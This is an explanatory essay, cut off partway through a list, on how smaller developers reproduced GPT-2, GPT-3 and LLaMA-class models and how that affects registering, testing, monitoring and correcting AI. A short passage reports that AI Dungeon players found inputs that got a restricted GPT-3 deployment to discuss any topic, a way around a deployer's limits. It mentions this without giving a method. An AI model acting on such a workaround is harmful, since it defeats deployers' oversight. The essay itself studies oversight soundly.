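# How smaller organisations learned to train large language models, and what this changes for safety oversight

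## How a language model is made, and where oversight can act on it

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes how probable each possible continuation is, adds one of them to the passage, and repeats. Chat assistants, coding tools and agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating other software) all work this way. A few large developers were the first to train each new kind of large language model. Other organisations then reproduced the methods, often for less money, and many published the resulting models for anyone to download. This affects safety oversight because every means of oversight requires the developer to do something, such as report a training run or withdraw a faulty model. Whether a developer can comply depends on how it made and released the model.

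### From raw text to a trained model

Developers start with text and use a program called a tokenizer to cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. It splits 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567 so that the tokens line up with place value, which helps with arithmetic. A text usually has more tokens than words. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a web dataset at OpenAI that held 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word.

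A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, or weights, arranged in layers. These determine how the model turns the tokens it receives into a score for every possible next token. The architecture fixes how the layers connect, and training sets the weights. Anyone who has the file of weights and knows the architecture has a working copy of the model.

Pretraining is the first stage and usually the largest. The software shows the model a stretch of text, compares the model's predicted probabilities with the token that follows, and computes a loss, which is high when the model gave that token a low probability. The software then works out how each parameter contributed to the loss and adjusts all of them slightly to lower it. Training on trillions of tokens produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

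Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer repeats the same procedure on a much smaller set of worked examples, such as questions with good answers. Many developers add preference tuning, in which each example is a pair of answers and training makes the better one more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. When a program can check the result, developers call the score a verifiable reward. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess puzzles to study reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. Mathematical answers and software tests allow the same kind of scoring. Developers use reinforcement learning mainly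 to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how long each stage took for the larger model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. That model has 32 billion parameters. The main pretraining run covered 5.5 trillion tokens and took about 9.5 days on 512 graphics processors (GPUs), then 35 days on 1,024. Training on a selected mix of mathematics, code and other high-quality text, and on long documents, took another two and a half days. Post-training took about nine days, partly because the team had to repeat runs to find good settings. At $2 per GPU-hour, the 56 days would cost $2.75 million. That excludes the team's earlier work developing the training recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

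Developers can also shorten the work by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. After pretraining INTELLECT-1, the company Prime Intellect ran 16 rounds of fine-tuning. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) lists logits from Llama 405B, a much larger model from Meta, among the training data. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to candidate next tokens. They carry more information than the finished text because they also show which other words the larger model scored as likely. Meta had published Llama's weights, so anyone with enough hardware could compute its logits. A customer who sees only a closed model's written answers can still collect them and fine-tune on them, though closed developers object to this practice.

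### Counting the compute

The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues derived the standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of 6 comes from two steps. To make a prediction, the computer performs one multiplication and one addition for each parameter and each token, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, another 4.

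OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). The rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. (The paper reports 3.14 × 10^23 because it uses a more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters.) A machine performing 10^15 operations per second would need ten years to do this. By the same rule, the main pretraining run of Olmo 3 took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times as much as GPT-3. A non-profit carried out that run with less than $3 million of computing time.

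The estimate leaves out the attention operation, which relates the tokens of a passage to one another and, according to the GPT-3 paper, typically accounts for less than 10% of the total compute. The result also depends on which parameters are counted in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for any one token. *ÜberWeb* (2026) counts only these active parameters and, with 17 trillion training tokens, gets 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion would give a figure about 30 times as high.

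A larger gap is opening at reinforcement learning, where much of the computing goes into generating attempts, which the count of pretraining tokens does not include. Shen and colleagues therefore treat reinforcement-learning compute as a separate quantity. In their chess experiments, the optimal share of compute for reinforcement learning rose with the total compute budget, from 5% to 32% for a model of 20 million parameters. These models are tiny, and the percentages may not hold for large ones. Still, a law that places duties on developers above a compute threshold has to specify which stages of training count.

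### What an outsider can see, change and run

What outsiders can do with two nearly identical models can differ greatly, depending on what the developers release. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of model: those that people can use only through the developer's service, such as Anthropic's Claude; open-weight models; and models released with their weights, training data and code. Lambert calls the last group open source. Ettinger and colleagues call them fully open, which avoids confusion with the many open-weight models that people loosely call open source.

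| Form of release | What an outsider can see | What an outsider can change | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The answers, and whatever the developer chooses to document | The prompt, and any settings or tuning the host offers | On the host's machines, under the host's terms |
| Open-weight model | Every parameter, though often not the data or code behind them | The parameters themselves, through further training | On any sufficiently powerful machine |
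| Fully open model | Parameters, training data and training code | Any stage of training, given enough compute | On any sufficiently powerful machine |

With hosted access, prompts go to the provider. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) point out in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that an open-weight model can instead run on a university cluster or a laptop, where the researcher decides what to store. Companies also sell hosted access to open-weight models that other companies trained. These hosts can log and refuse requests just as a closed developer can, but their customers can leave and run the weights themselves.

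Full openness mostly adds the ability to investigate a model. Ai2 published Olmo 3 with intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), datasets and training logs, which lets outsiders trace a piece of the model's reasoning back to the text it trained on. Some releases fall in between. Lambert notes that Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models.

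### The second wave

When one developer has shown that a method works, others reproduce or adapt it. The models they build this way make up a second wave, and each new method has had one. The organisations behind these models are followers only in the sense that somebody else used the method first, and they may still add ideas of their own. For example, Sirovatka and colleagues took the design of Trinity Large's expert layers, and much of its tokenizer, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When their early runs were unstable, they devised a new way of spreading work among the experts as part of the remedy.

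Followers differ in how much of the process they carry out. Some pretrain large models from scratch, as Arcee AI did with Trinity Large, working with Prime Intellect and the data company DatologyAI. This requires trillions of tokens, a large cluster and people who can keep a long run stable. Others work at smaller scale and publish complete training recipes. Ai2 is the clearest case, and its documentation, which lets others repeat the work, is as much a contribution as its models.

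A further group only post-trains weights that somebody else has published. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect took the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and applied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on up to 512 GPUs. The paper reports a score 8% above that of Z.ai's own post-trained version on one coding benchmark. Prime Intellect has also helped to pretrain a different large model, so the categories describe projects better than they describe organisations.

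Post-training somebody else's weights is attractive because much of the result seems to depend on the base model. Shen and colleagues tested 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning and found that the loss at the end of pretraining predicted how well a model would perform after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models with longer pretraining also improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter language model they trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. If the pattern holds at larger scale, an organisation that downloads a strong base model gets most of the benefit of the original developer's spending, and its own spending on compute is a poor guide to what the finished model can do.

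Composer 2, a coding model from the programming-tool company Cursor, falls between a model pretrained from scratch and one made only by adjusting how an existing model responds. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, continued its pretraining on a large data mix that was mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning.

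### Four functions of oversight

Oversight of these models involves four functions: knowing who is training a model, testing it before release, monitoring its use and correcting it afterwards. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the technical tools needed for such functions and stresses that many remain hypothetical.

A developer can make a training run known by declaring it and keeping records that support the declaration. Otherwise, an authority has to infer the run from traces such as large orders of chips or cloud computing, and Reuel and colleagues list checking where chips are and what they are computing among the unsolved problems. A duty to report would also have to specify who declares what, as Composer 2 shows. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement of 20 March 2026 in which Moonshot, responding to reports, confirmed that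 its model was the foundation and that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's platform. Three companies were therefore involved in one product. *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor's own account by Rush, also names the base model. For the successor, Composer 2.5, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data as undisclosed.

Testing before release requires the developer to leave time between the end of training and the launch, give testers access to the model, and accept a delay if they find something serious. Testers who can examine the model's weights can check more than those who see only its answers. Testing is harder if the developer plans to publish the weights, because other people can then retrain the model, and testing the original version is not enough to establish what a retrained version could do.

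Only whoever runs a model can monitor its use. The host has to keep records of prompts and answers, be able to link them to an account, and be able to refuse a request. OpenAI, for example, keeps even deleted prompts for 30 days, according to Stoltz and colleagues. Such records reduce users' privacy, which is one reason outside access to them remains an open problem. When somebody runs downloaded weights on their own machine, the developer receives no record.

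Correcting a model also depends on who controls the running copy. A host can replace the weights behind its service or add a filter, and every user then gets the corrected system. It can also close an account. A developer that has published weights can release a better version and ask people to switch, but the old copies keep working. Licences give developers some leverage over how people use those copies. Google's terms for the first three generations of its Gemma models allow it to restrict use remotely. Lambert observes that courts have not tested many such conditions. Google released Gemma 4 under a standard permissive licence.

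In the second wave, more organisations could train capable models, and many of them published the weights. These two changes are easy to confuse, but they affect oversight differently. If a hundred companies trained frontier models (the most capable of their time) and all kept the weights on their own servers, a regulator would struggle to find and test every model, but each company could still log use and repair faults. If a single company trained such models and published the weights of every one, the regulator would know whom to approach before release, but nobody could recall the copies afterwards. The history since 2019 mixes the two cases, so an assessment of oversight has to separate the functions that depended on there being few developers from those that depended on the weights staying private.

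## 2019 to 2022: withheld weights and the first reproductions of GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only a small version of it. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue coherently for a page or more, though it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company explained that people might use such a model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, including fake news articles, spam and messages impersonating someone. It therefore withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of all but the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters. (OpenAI first gave the sizes of the two smaller versions as 117 and 345 million,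 and later listed them as 124 and 355 million.)

### Staged release

OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce its results, but hoped that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the implications. In May 2019 it adopted staged release, in which a developer publishes a family of models from smallest to largest and studies the effects of each before publishing the next. OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version that month, the 774-million version in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it shared the larger versions with selected research partners. In August, MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers considered the approach a smart precaution while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

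Staged release assumes that developers can learn from small models what to expect of large ones. In an August 2019 report quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI gave this as a reason for spacing out the releases. The assumption held reasonably well for GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text out of 10, and the score rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the full model.

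*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) showed that abilities can also appear abruptly as models grow. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was correct 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. A developer who had tested only the smaller versions would have had little warning of this jump.

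### The reproductions of GPT-2

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, did most of the work on his copy of GPT-2 in April and May 2019. He had no research funding, but Google gave him free use of its AI processors (TPUs) through the TensorFlow Research Cloud, a programme for researchers. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about a week on a machine he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that he had also spent €600 to €800 on other cloud services and about 200 hours of his own time. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

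The model was much weaker than GPT-2. Leahy's *Addendum* compares the two by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's model scored 109.47. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the scores were 18.67 and 43.79, and on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of mostly newspaper text, they were 36.51 and 202.29.

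Leahy had the published paper and enough hardware but lacked OpenAI's training code and some of its settings. He collected his own data and guessed how OpenAI had joined the texts together. He also used a different method of adjusting the weights, because the standard one needed more memory than his TPUs had. He misjudged the result at first because of mistakes in his evaluation, including letting training and test data mix. Leahy thought the faults would be easy to fix but decided against releasing the model. He feared that someone could use it as a shortcut to a better one, and that releasing it would undermine his message.

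Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling, got much closer. They started from the public code of Grover, a model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that generates and detects fake news. Grover's developers had trained it on a similarly large body of text, so the students could keep most of its settings. To imitate OpenAI's dataset, they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with more than three upvotes, then removed near-duplicates and short documents. *OpenGPT-2* reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. It estimated the cost at about $50,000, the value of cloud computing that Google provided for free.

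Gokaslan and Cohen published their model's weights after OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 but before it released the full model. They argued that many others could do the same, and that defenders needed large language models to detect the text that such models generate. They also published their dataset, which spared later projects the work of building one. Leahy's attempt shows that a paper alone may not be enough to reproduce a model. Gokaslan and Cohen probably did better in large part because they had working code from a similar project.

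### What the GPT-2 delay achieved

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model nine months after announcing it, but other groups had comparable models before then. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. No one had yet published a model of the full size, partly because other developers chose to hold back. Grover's developers withheld their largest versions at first, and Hugging Face decided not to release its large GPT-2 model. Staged release depends on this kind of coordination, as Shevlane argues in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, and two students who disagreed with the policy could end it for everyone.

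OpenAI's partners used the delay for research. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Anyone who downloaded the published weights could do the same. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. In August the company had estimated that a practical detector would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%, so the delay did not produce a reliable defence.

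By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged it could not know about every threat. It is hard to credit the delay for this, because the smaller versions were already public and the full model's text was only slightly more convincing. The model may have been less dangerous than OpenAI had feared. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement, later warned against using imagined future risks to justify policy, in remarks that Willison (2024) reproduced. Clark still supported the announcement's recommendation that governments monitor the spread of AI more systematically.

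Such a delay also becomes less effective as computing gets cheaper. By May 2024, according to Willison (2024), the programmer Andrej Karpathy had written software that could train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

### Why GPT-3 was available only as a service

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 and began offering the model the following month through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to OpenAI's machines and receive the model's continuation. OpenAI kept the weights private, partly because fees would help pay for research and few customers could have run the model themselves. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes, while a data-centre GPU of the time had 32 or 40 gigabytes of memory.

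The API also let OpenAI keep control over the model after release, which staged release could not. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants in an October 2020 workshop thought the API made it easier for OpenAI to constrain the use of GPT-3 than publishing the model would have. But they found it unclear who should get access and how a large community of outside researchers could test the model for misuse.

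Hosting a model did not guarantee control over every use. The developers of the game AI Dungeon had GPT-3 fine-tuned for fantasy role-playing, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic, which Ganguli and colleagues describe as a back door to the general model.

### Private copies, then public ones

Other companies could afford to build their own versions and did so. Ganguli and colleagues charted announcements of language models with 100 billion to 530 billion parameters and found a spike about a year after GPT-3. The developers included Baidu, Huawei and Inspur in China, Naver in South Korea, AI21 Labs in Israel, and Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia. At the time of the study, in early 2022, the largest language models that anyone could download had 6 billion to 20 billion parameters.

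*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of case studies by Ben Cottier published by Rethink Priorities in 2022, is the fullest account of how GPT-3's methods spread. Cottier examined nine models in depth and consulted about 30 experts, including people who had built some of the models. He gave most of his estimates with a 90% range, meaning he thought it had a 90% chance of containing the true value. The ranges below are all of this kind.

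#### EleutherAI and GPT-NeoX-20B

Leahy co-founded EleutherAI in 2020 as an online collective of volunteers who wanted to replicate GPT-3. OpenAI had not published GPT-3's training data, so the group assembled the Pile, a dataset of about 825 gigabytes from 22 sources including scientific papers, books, code and web pages, and published it at the end of 2020. It then trained a series of increasingly large models and released GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters, in February 2022.

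Google's free computing programme had been enough for EleutherAI's smaller models but not for one of this size. CoreWeave, which was starting a cloud computing business, lent the group GPUs free of charge. In return, CoreWeave got its hardware tested and learned what customers would need to train large models.

Cottier also estimated that copying GPT-3's hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights) saved the group about one month, with a range of zero to three. The estimated delays were about two months (one to six) from the lack of a complete public implementation, and four weeks (one to ten) from the lack of a large enough dataset and the code to process one. The team used only about a third of its total computing for preliminary work. Stella Biderman, a leading contributor, attributed this to experience with earlier models and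 some luck.

Cottier estimates that the final run took about 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP, compared with 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3. (One of his posts says the run used roughly three times GPT-3's compute, but his figures put it at about a third.) GPT-NeoX-20B performed worse than GPT-3, so the group had not achieved its original aim.

EleutherAI seems to have stopped at 20 billion parameters mainly because it lacked hardware. Sid Black, the main contributor, told Cottier that the group had become limited by compute and probably could have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more GPUs. After reading Cottier's doubts about this, Black put his confidence at 40% to 50%. Some people have claimed that the group stopped partly by choice. Both explanations could be true, but there is little evidence of deliberate restraint.

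#### The software that made large runs possible

Training a model takes far more memory than running a finished one. With the usual method, the system stores about 16 bytes for every parameter: the weight itself, the latest adjustment, and running averages of past adjustments. For 175 billion parameters this comes to about 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 35 80-gigabyte GPUs before they process any text. Developers therefore have to divide the model among many GPUs and keep all of them busy.

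Nvidia published the first version of Megatron-LM, its software for training a model across many GPUs, in September 2019 and described an extended version in 2021. The extended version combines three techniques. Data parallelism gives copies of the model different pieces of text and averages the resulting adjustments. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within each layer among several GPUs. Pipeline parallelism places different layers on different GPUs, and each GPU passes its results to the next. Microsoft's DeepSpeed, another public package, saves memory by dividing the stored training values among GPUs that would otherwise each keep a full copy.

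EleutherAI, AI21 Labs and the developers of BLOOM used both packages, and Meta used Megatron-LM for its own model. Black found the tools frustrating to extend but valued Megatron-LM's speed. The packages reduced waste and the expertise a team needed, but did little to lower the computing bill.

#### OPT-175B

In May 2022, Meta published OPT-175B, an explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3 with the same number of parameters. Meta released the training code to everyone and the weights to researchers who applied. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people (range 200 to 3,000) could qualify for access to the weights.

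Meta also published the team's logbook, a day-by-day record of what went wrong during the training run and how the engineers responded. Because of machine failures, the team restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines. When the loss rose suddenly, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate. Other teams could use the logbook to learn how to rescue a run of this size, which only a few companies had known how to do.

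#### BLOOM and GLM-130B

In July 2022, BigScience, an open research workshop started by Hugging Face, released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Two French state research agencies, CNRS and GENCI, contributed about €3 million worth of time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. Many researchers took part, but Stas Bekman of Hugging Face, who led much of the development, told Cottier that the engineering group probably had only three people. Anyone could download the weights under a licence that prohibited certain uses.

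Tsinghua University announced GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model, in August 2022. Zhipu AI, a start-up now known as Z.ai, sponsored the training on 96 servers with eight GPUs each. The developers reported that the model scored higher than GPT-3 on three tests, by 1 to 9 percentage points. They had an incentive to choose favourable tests, but Cottier thought GLM-130B was probably better than GPT-3. Cottier's account is inconsistent about who could get the weights. The announcement described them as public, but by October 2022 the university was asking people to apply.

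BLOOM and GLM-130B resembled GPT-3 in size and purpose but were not meant to be exact copies. Both needed an outside sponsor, while Meta did not. Sponsors were potential points of control for safety oversight, because CoreWeave, the French agencies and Zhipu each knew which large training run they were supporting.

### What it cost to replicate GPT-3

Cottier counted a model as a replication only if its developer trained it from random initial weights with an identical architecture, and its performance differed from the original's by no more than 2% on the same benchmarks. OPT-175B appeared 23 months after GPT-3 and only just qualified, since it was about 2% less accurate on average across 14 benchmarks.

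Cottier called the cut-off somewhat arbitrary and chose it partly because Meta's own paper described its model as comparable to GPT-3. Under a slightly stricter cut-off, nobody would have replicated GPT-3 by the end of the study, but several companies would have done so well before Meta if the definition had been looser and ignored architecture.

| Cottier's estimates (90% ranges in brackets) | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
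|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Computing cost of the whole project, including trials | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

The final run for OPT-175B cost about a seventh as much. Most of the saving came from better hardware. Meta used Nvidia's A100 GPU, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI had used, and by 2022 cloud companies rented the two at similar prices. Public software and published methods had also made the work easier. The figures for whole projects are less certain, because they rest on the assumption that a project uses two to five times as much computing as its final run.

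Cottier concluded that access to compute was the main obstacle, followed by expertise. He estimated that total computing costs for an average project were 16 times the cost of salaries (3 to 81 times). This ratio understates the importance of expertise, because salaries exclude the cost of finding or training people who can do the work. He also estimated that with about $2 million for computing ($0.5–5 million), only the top three to seven laboratories had the talent and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With about $10 million ($3–30 million), a team could afford more mistakes, so four people with a combined two years of experience on models of at least a billion parameters would be enough.

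Data was a smaller problem. Cottier put the cost of producing GPT-3's raw dataset at $660,000 ($270,000 to $1.3 million). Published details also helped a little. He estimated that disclosing all of a model's hyperparameters saves 8% (1% to 20%) of the computing cost of replicating it. Publicity about what GPT-3 could do accelerated the spread most, followed by sponsored computing and open-source training tools.

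He was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model from the first two years was developed by a company that worked on machine learning and had more than $10 million in capital, either alone or with a university or state body. No university, small company or independent group had trained one alone. An authority that wanted to know who was training such models would have had few organisations to check.

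Running a published model was much easier than training one. Cottier calculated that a user could run BLOOM for 24 hours and generate 150 million English words for $240, while the same amount of text from OpenAI's service would cost $4,000. He thought hundreds to thousands of people had the skills and resources to run such a model independently. He therefore recommended that efforts to limit the spread of such models focus on development.

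These are rough estimates from a small number of cases, and Cottier warned that many of his ranges span a factor of ten. He was also looking for ways to slow the spread of dangerous AI. The ranking of obstacles seems more reliable than any single figure, because EleutherAI's volunteers had the skill to train a 20-billion-parameter model but lacked the hardware for a larger one.

### The expected head start

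Tamkin and colleagues report that participants at the October 2020 workshop suggested a leading developer might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce its results. The participants wanted leading developers to use this time to set norms for the field.

The forecast was accurate for the best-resourced competitor. DeepMind finished training Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. Cottier estimates that OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, which would mean DeepMind completed its model 14 months after OpenAI. He also estimates that OpenAI delayed its paper about four months longer than evaluation and writing required. DeepMind did not publish its results until December 2021, so outsiders could not have known before then that it had surpassed GPT-3.

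Everyone else took longer than forecast to reproduce GPT-3. Naver announced a Korean-language model of similar size 12 months after GPT-3, though Cottier gave it only a 50% chance of being as capable. AI21 Labs had a model after 15 months and, like OpenAI, offered it only as a service. Approved researchers could download a replica after 23 months, and BLOOM, a model of similar size, was available to anyone after about 26 months.

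OpenAI's decision to withhold the weights thus delayed smaller organisations for about two years, but it did little to stop DeepMind or Google, which already had the engineers, data and computing power. According to Cottier, they had not known that a much larger language model would be so useful, and they learned this from OpenAI's paper without needing the weights. He estimated that without the published research, another developer would have taken about six months (with a range of 1 to 18 months) to discover GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it.

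The delay helped oversight mainly because, during those two years, most people who used a model as capable as GPT-3 did so through a company that could log requests and close accounts. It lasted because training was expensive. Developers made less progress on the wider aim of setting norms. Ganguli and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers still had no standards for deploying large models safely.

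### The Chinchilla result

In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers could get the same performance with much less compute. They trained more than 400 models to find the best combination of model size and training text for a given amount of compute. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of any additional compute into a larger model, but the DeepMind team found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which is only 1.7 tokens per parameter.

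The usual estimate of training compute shows what this would have meant for GPT-3. If N is the number of parameters and the number of tokens is 20N, then:

6 × N × 20N = 120N² = 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP

This gives about 51 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. With the same compute, OpenAI could have trained a model less than a third the size of GPT-3 on more than three times as much text.

One of the formulas in the DeepMind paper explains why this would have been better. It predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D:

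loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset were. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little text. For GPT-3 these penalties are about 0.06 and 0.25, so a shortage of text accounted for most of the loss that OpenAI could have avoided. The 51-billion-parameter alternative has penalties of 0.09 and 0.18, which lowers the predicted loss from 2.00 to 1.96. DeepMind tested the idea of training a smaller model on more text by using the same compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher, which had four times as many parameters.

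A follower could use the result to match an existing model cheaply. Cottier calculated that a developer could reach GPT-3's predicted loss with 15 billion parameters, 1.17 trillion tokens and 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the original compute. This is 78 tokens per parameter, because he minimised compute with the loss formula, which gives smaller models than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The final run would cost about $290,000 on the developer's own hardware ($120,000 to $780,000) or $960,000 on rented machines ($380,000 to $2.6 million). The model would match GPT-3 only approximately, because two models with the same loss can differ on particular tasks.

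Based on the lower cost alone, Cottier expected about 100 more developers to train GPT-3-like models by August 2024. He reduced this to 20 to allow for the shortage of expertise, an adjustment he described as intuitive. The smaller size mattered as much as the lower training cost, since the weights of a 15-billion-parameter model take up 30 gigabytes and fit on a single data-centre GPU. The main new requirement was more text, about four times what OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Meta trained its LLaMA models on 1 trillion to 1.4 trillion tokens and announced them in February 2023.

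## 2023: the LLaMA leak and low-cost chat models

Meta designed LLaMA to run with little compute. DeepMind's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter leaves out the compute needed to use a model after training. That use takes roughly 2 operations per parameter for every token, so smaller models need less compute to run. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) therefore trained the smaller models in *LLaMA* on many more tokens than the rule recommends. The smallest, LLaMA 7B, has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, about 150 per parameter. The largest has 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is close to the rule.

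By the usual estimate, LLaMA 7B took 4.0 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Under the 20-token rule, the same compute would train an 18-billion-parameter model on 370 billion tokens. DeepMind's loss formula predicts almost the same loss for both (within 0.01), but the larger model would need 2.7 times as much compute per token to run and take up 37 gigabytes instead of 13.

LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version ran on a single V100 GPU. It scored higher than GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although GPT-3 has more than ten times as many parameters. The 65-billion-parameter version was competitive with Chinchilla and with Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. It trailed both by a few points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and Touvron and colleagues suggested that its training data contained too few books. They used only publicly available text. Two-thirds was filtered web pages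 from the Common Crawl archive, and some of the books came from EleutherAI's Pile. Other developers could therefore collect similar data, but few could afford the computing. Training the largest model took about 21 days on 2,048 A100 GPUs, or roughly a million GPU-hours.

### The leak

Meta announced the models on 24 February 2023. The company said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it would grant access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, under a non-commercial licence. It had used a similar arrangement for OPT-175B the year before.

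On 3 March somebody posted a torrent of LLaMA's weights on the anonymous forum 4chan, as reported in Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A torrent lets people download a file from one another, so no single server holds the only copy. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called the posting the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

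Meta's restriction depended on every recipient honouring the agreement. If, for illustration, 1,000 people have the weights and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of passing them on, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Careful vetting of individuals may therefore not protect a file that many people hold. Once a public copy existed, Meta could gain little by withdrawing access from approved researchers.

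In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have expected the weights to spread and appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had chosen them, what it had done to prevent redistribution and whether it was tracking misuse. They also asked whether it had considered offering access through an API or on its own machines instead.

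The senators acknowledged that open models help outside researchers find faults and can limit the power of large companies. But they argued that a company can update a centralised model when people abuse it, while a public copy remains available to criminals. They noted that ChatGPT refused to write a message asking the recipient for money while posing as their son, but LLaMA wrote it. This difference was mostly because LLaMA was a base model that nobody had trained to refuse requests, though the example was still a fair description of what anyone could now download.

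VentureBeat reported that some experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Meta announced Llama 2 the following month and later published the weights of much larger Llama models, so the leak did not lead the company to keep its models private.

### The Alpaca recipe

As a base model, LLaMA often failed to follow instructions. On 13 March, ten days after the leak, researchers at Stanford University showed how cheaply a developer could change this. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, describe four steps:

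1. They took LLaMA 7B as their base model.
2. They started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project, Self-Instruct.
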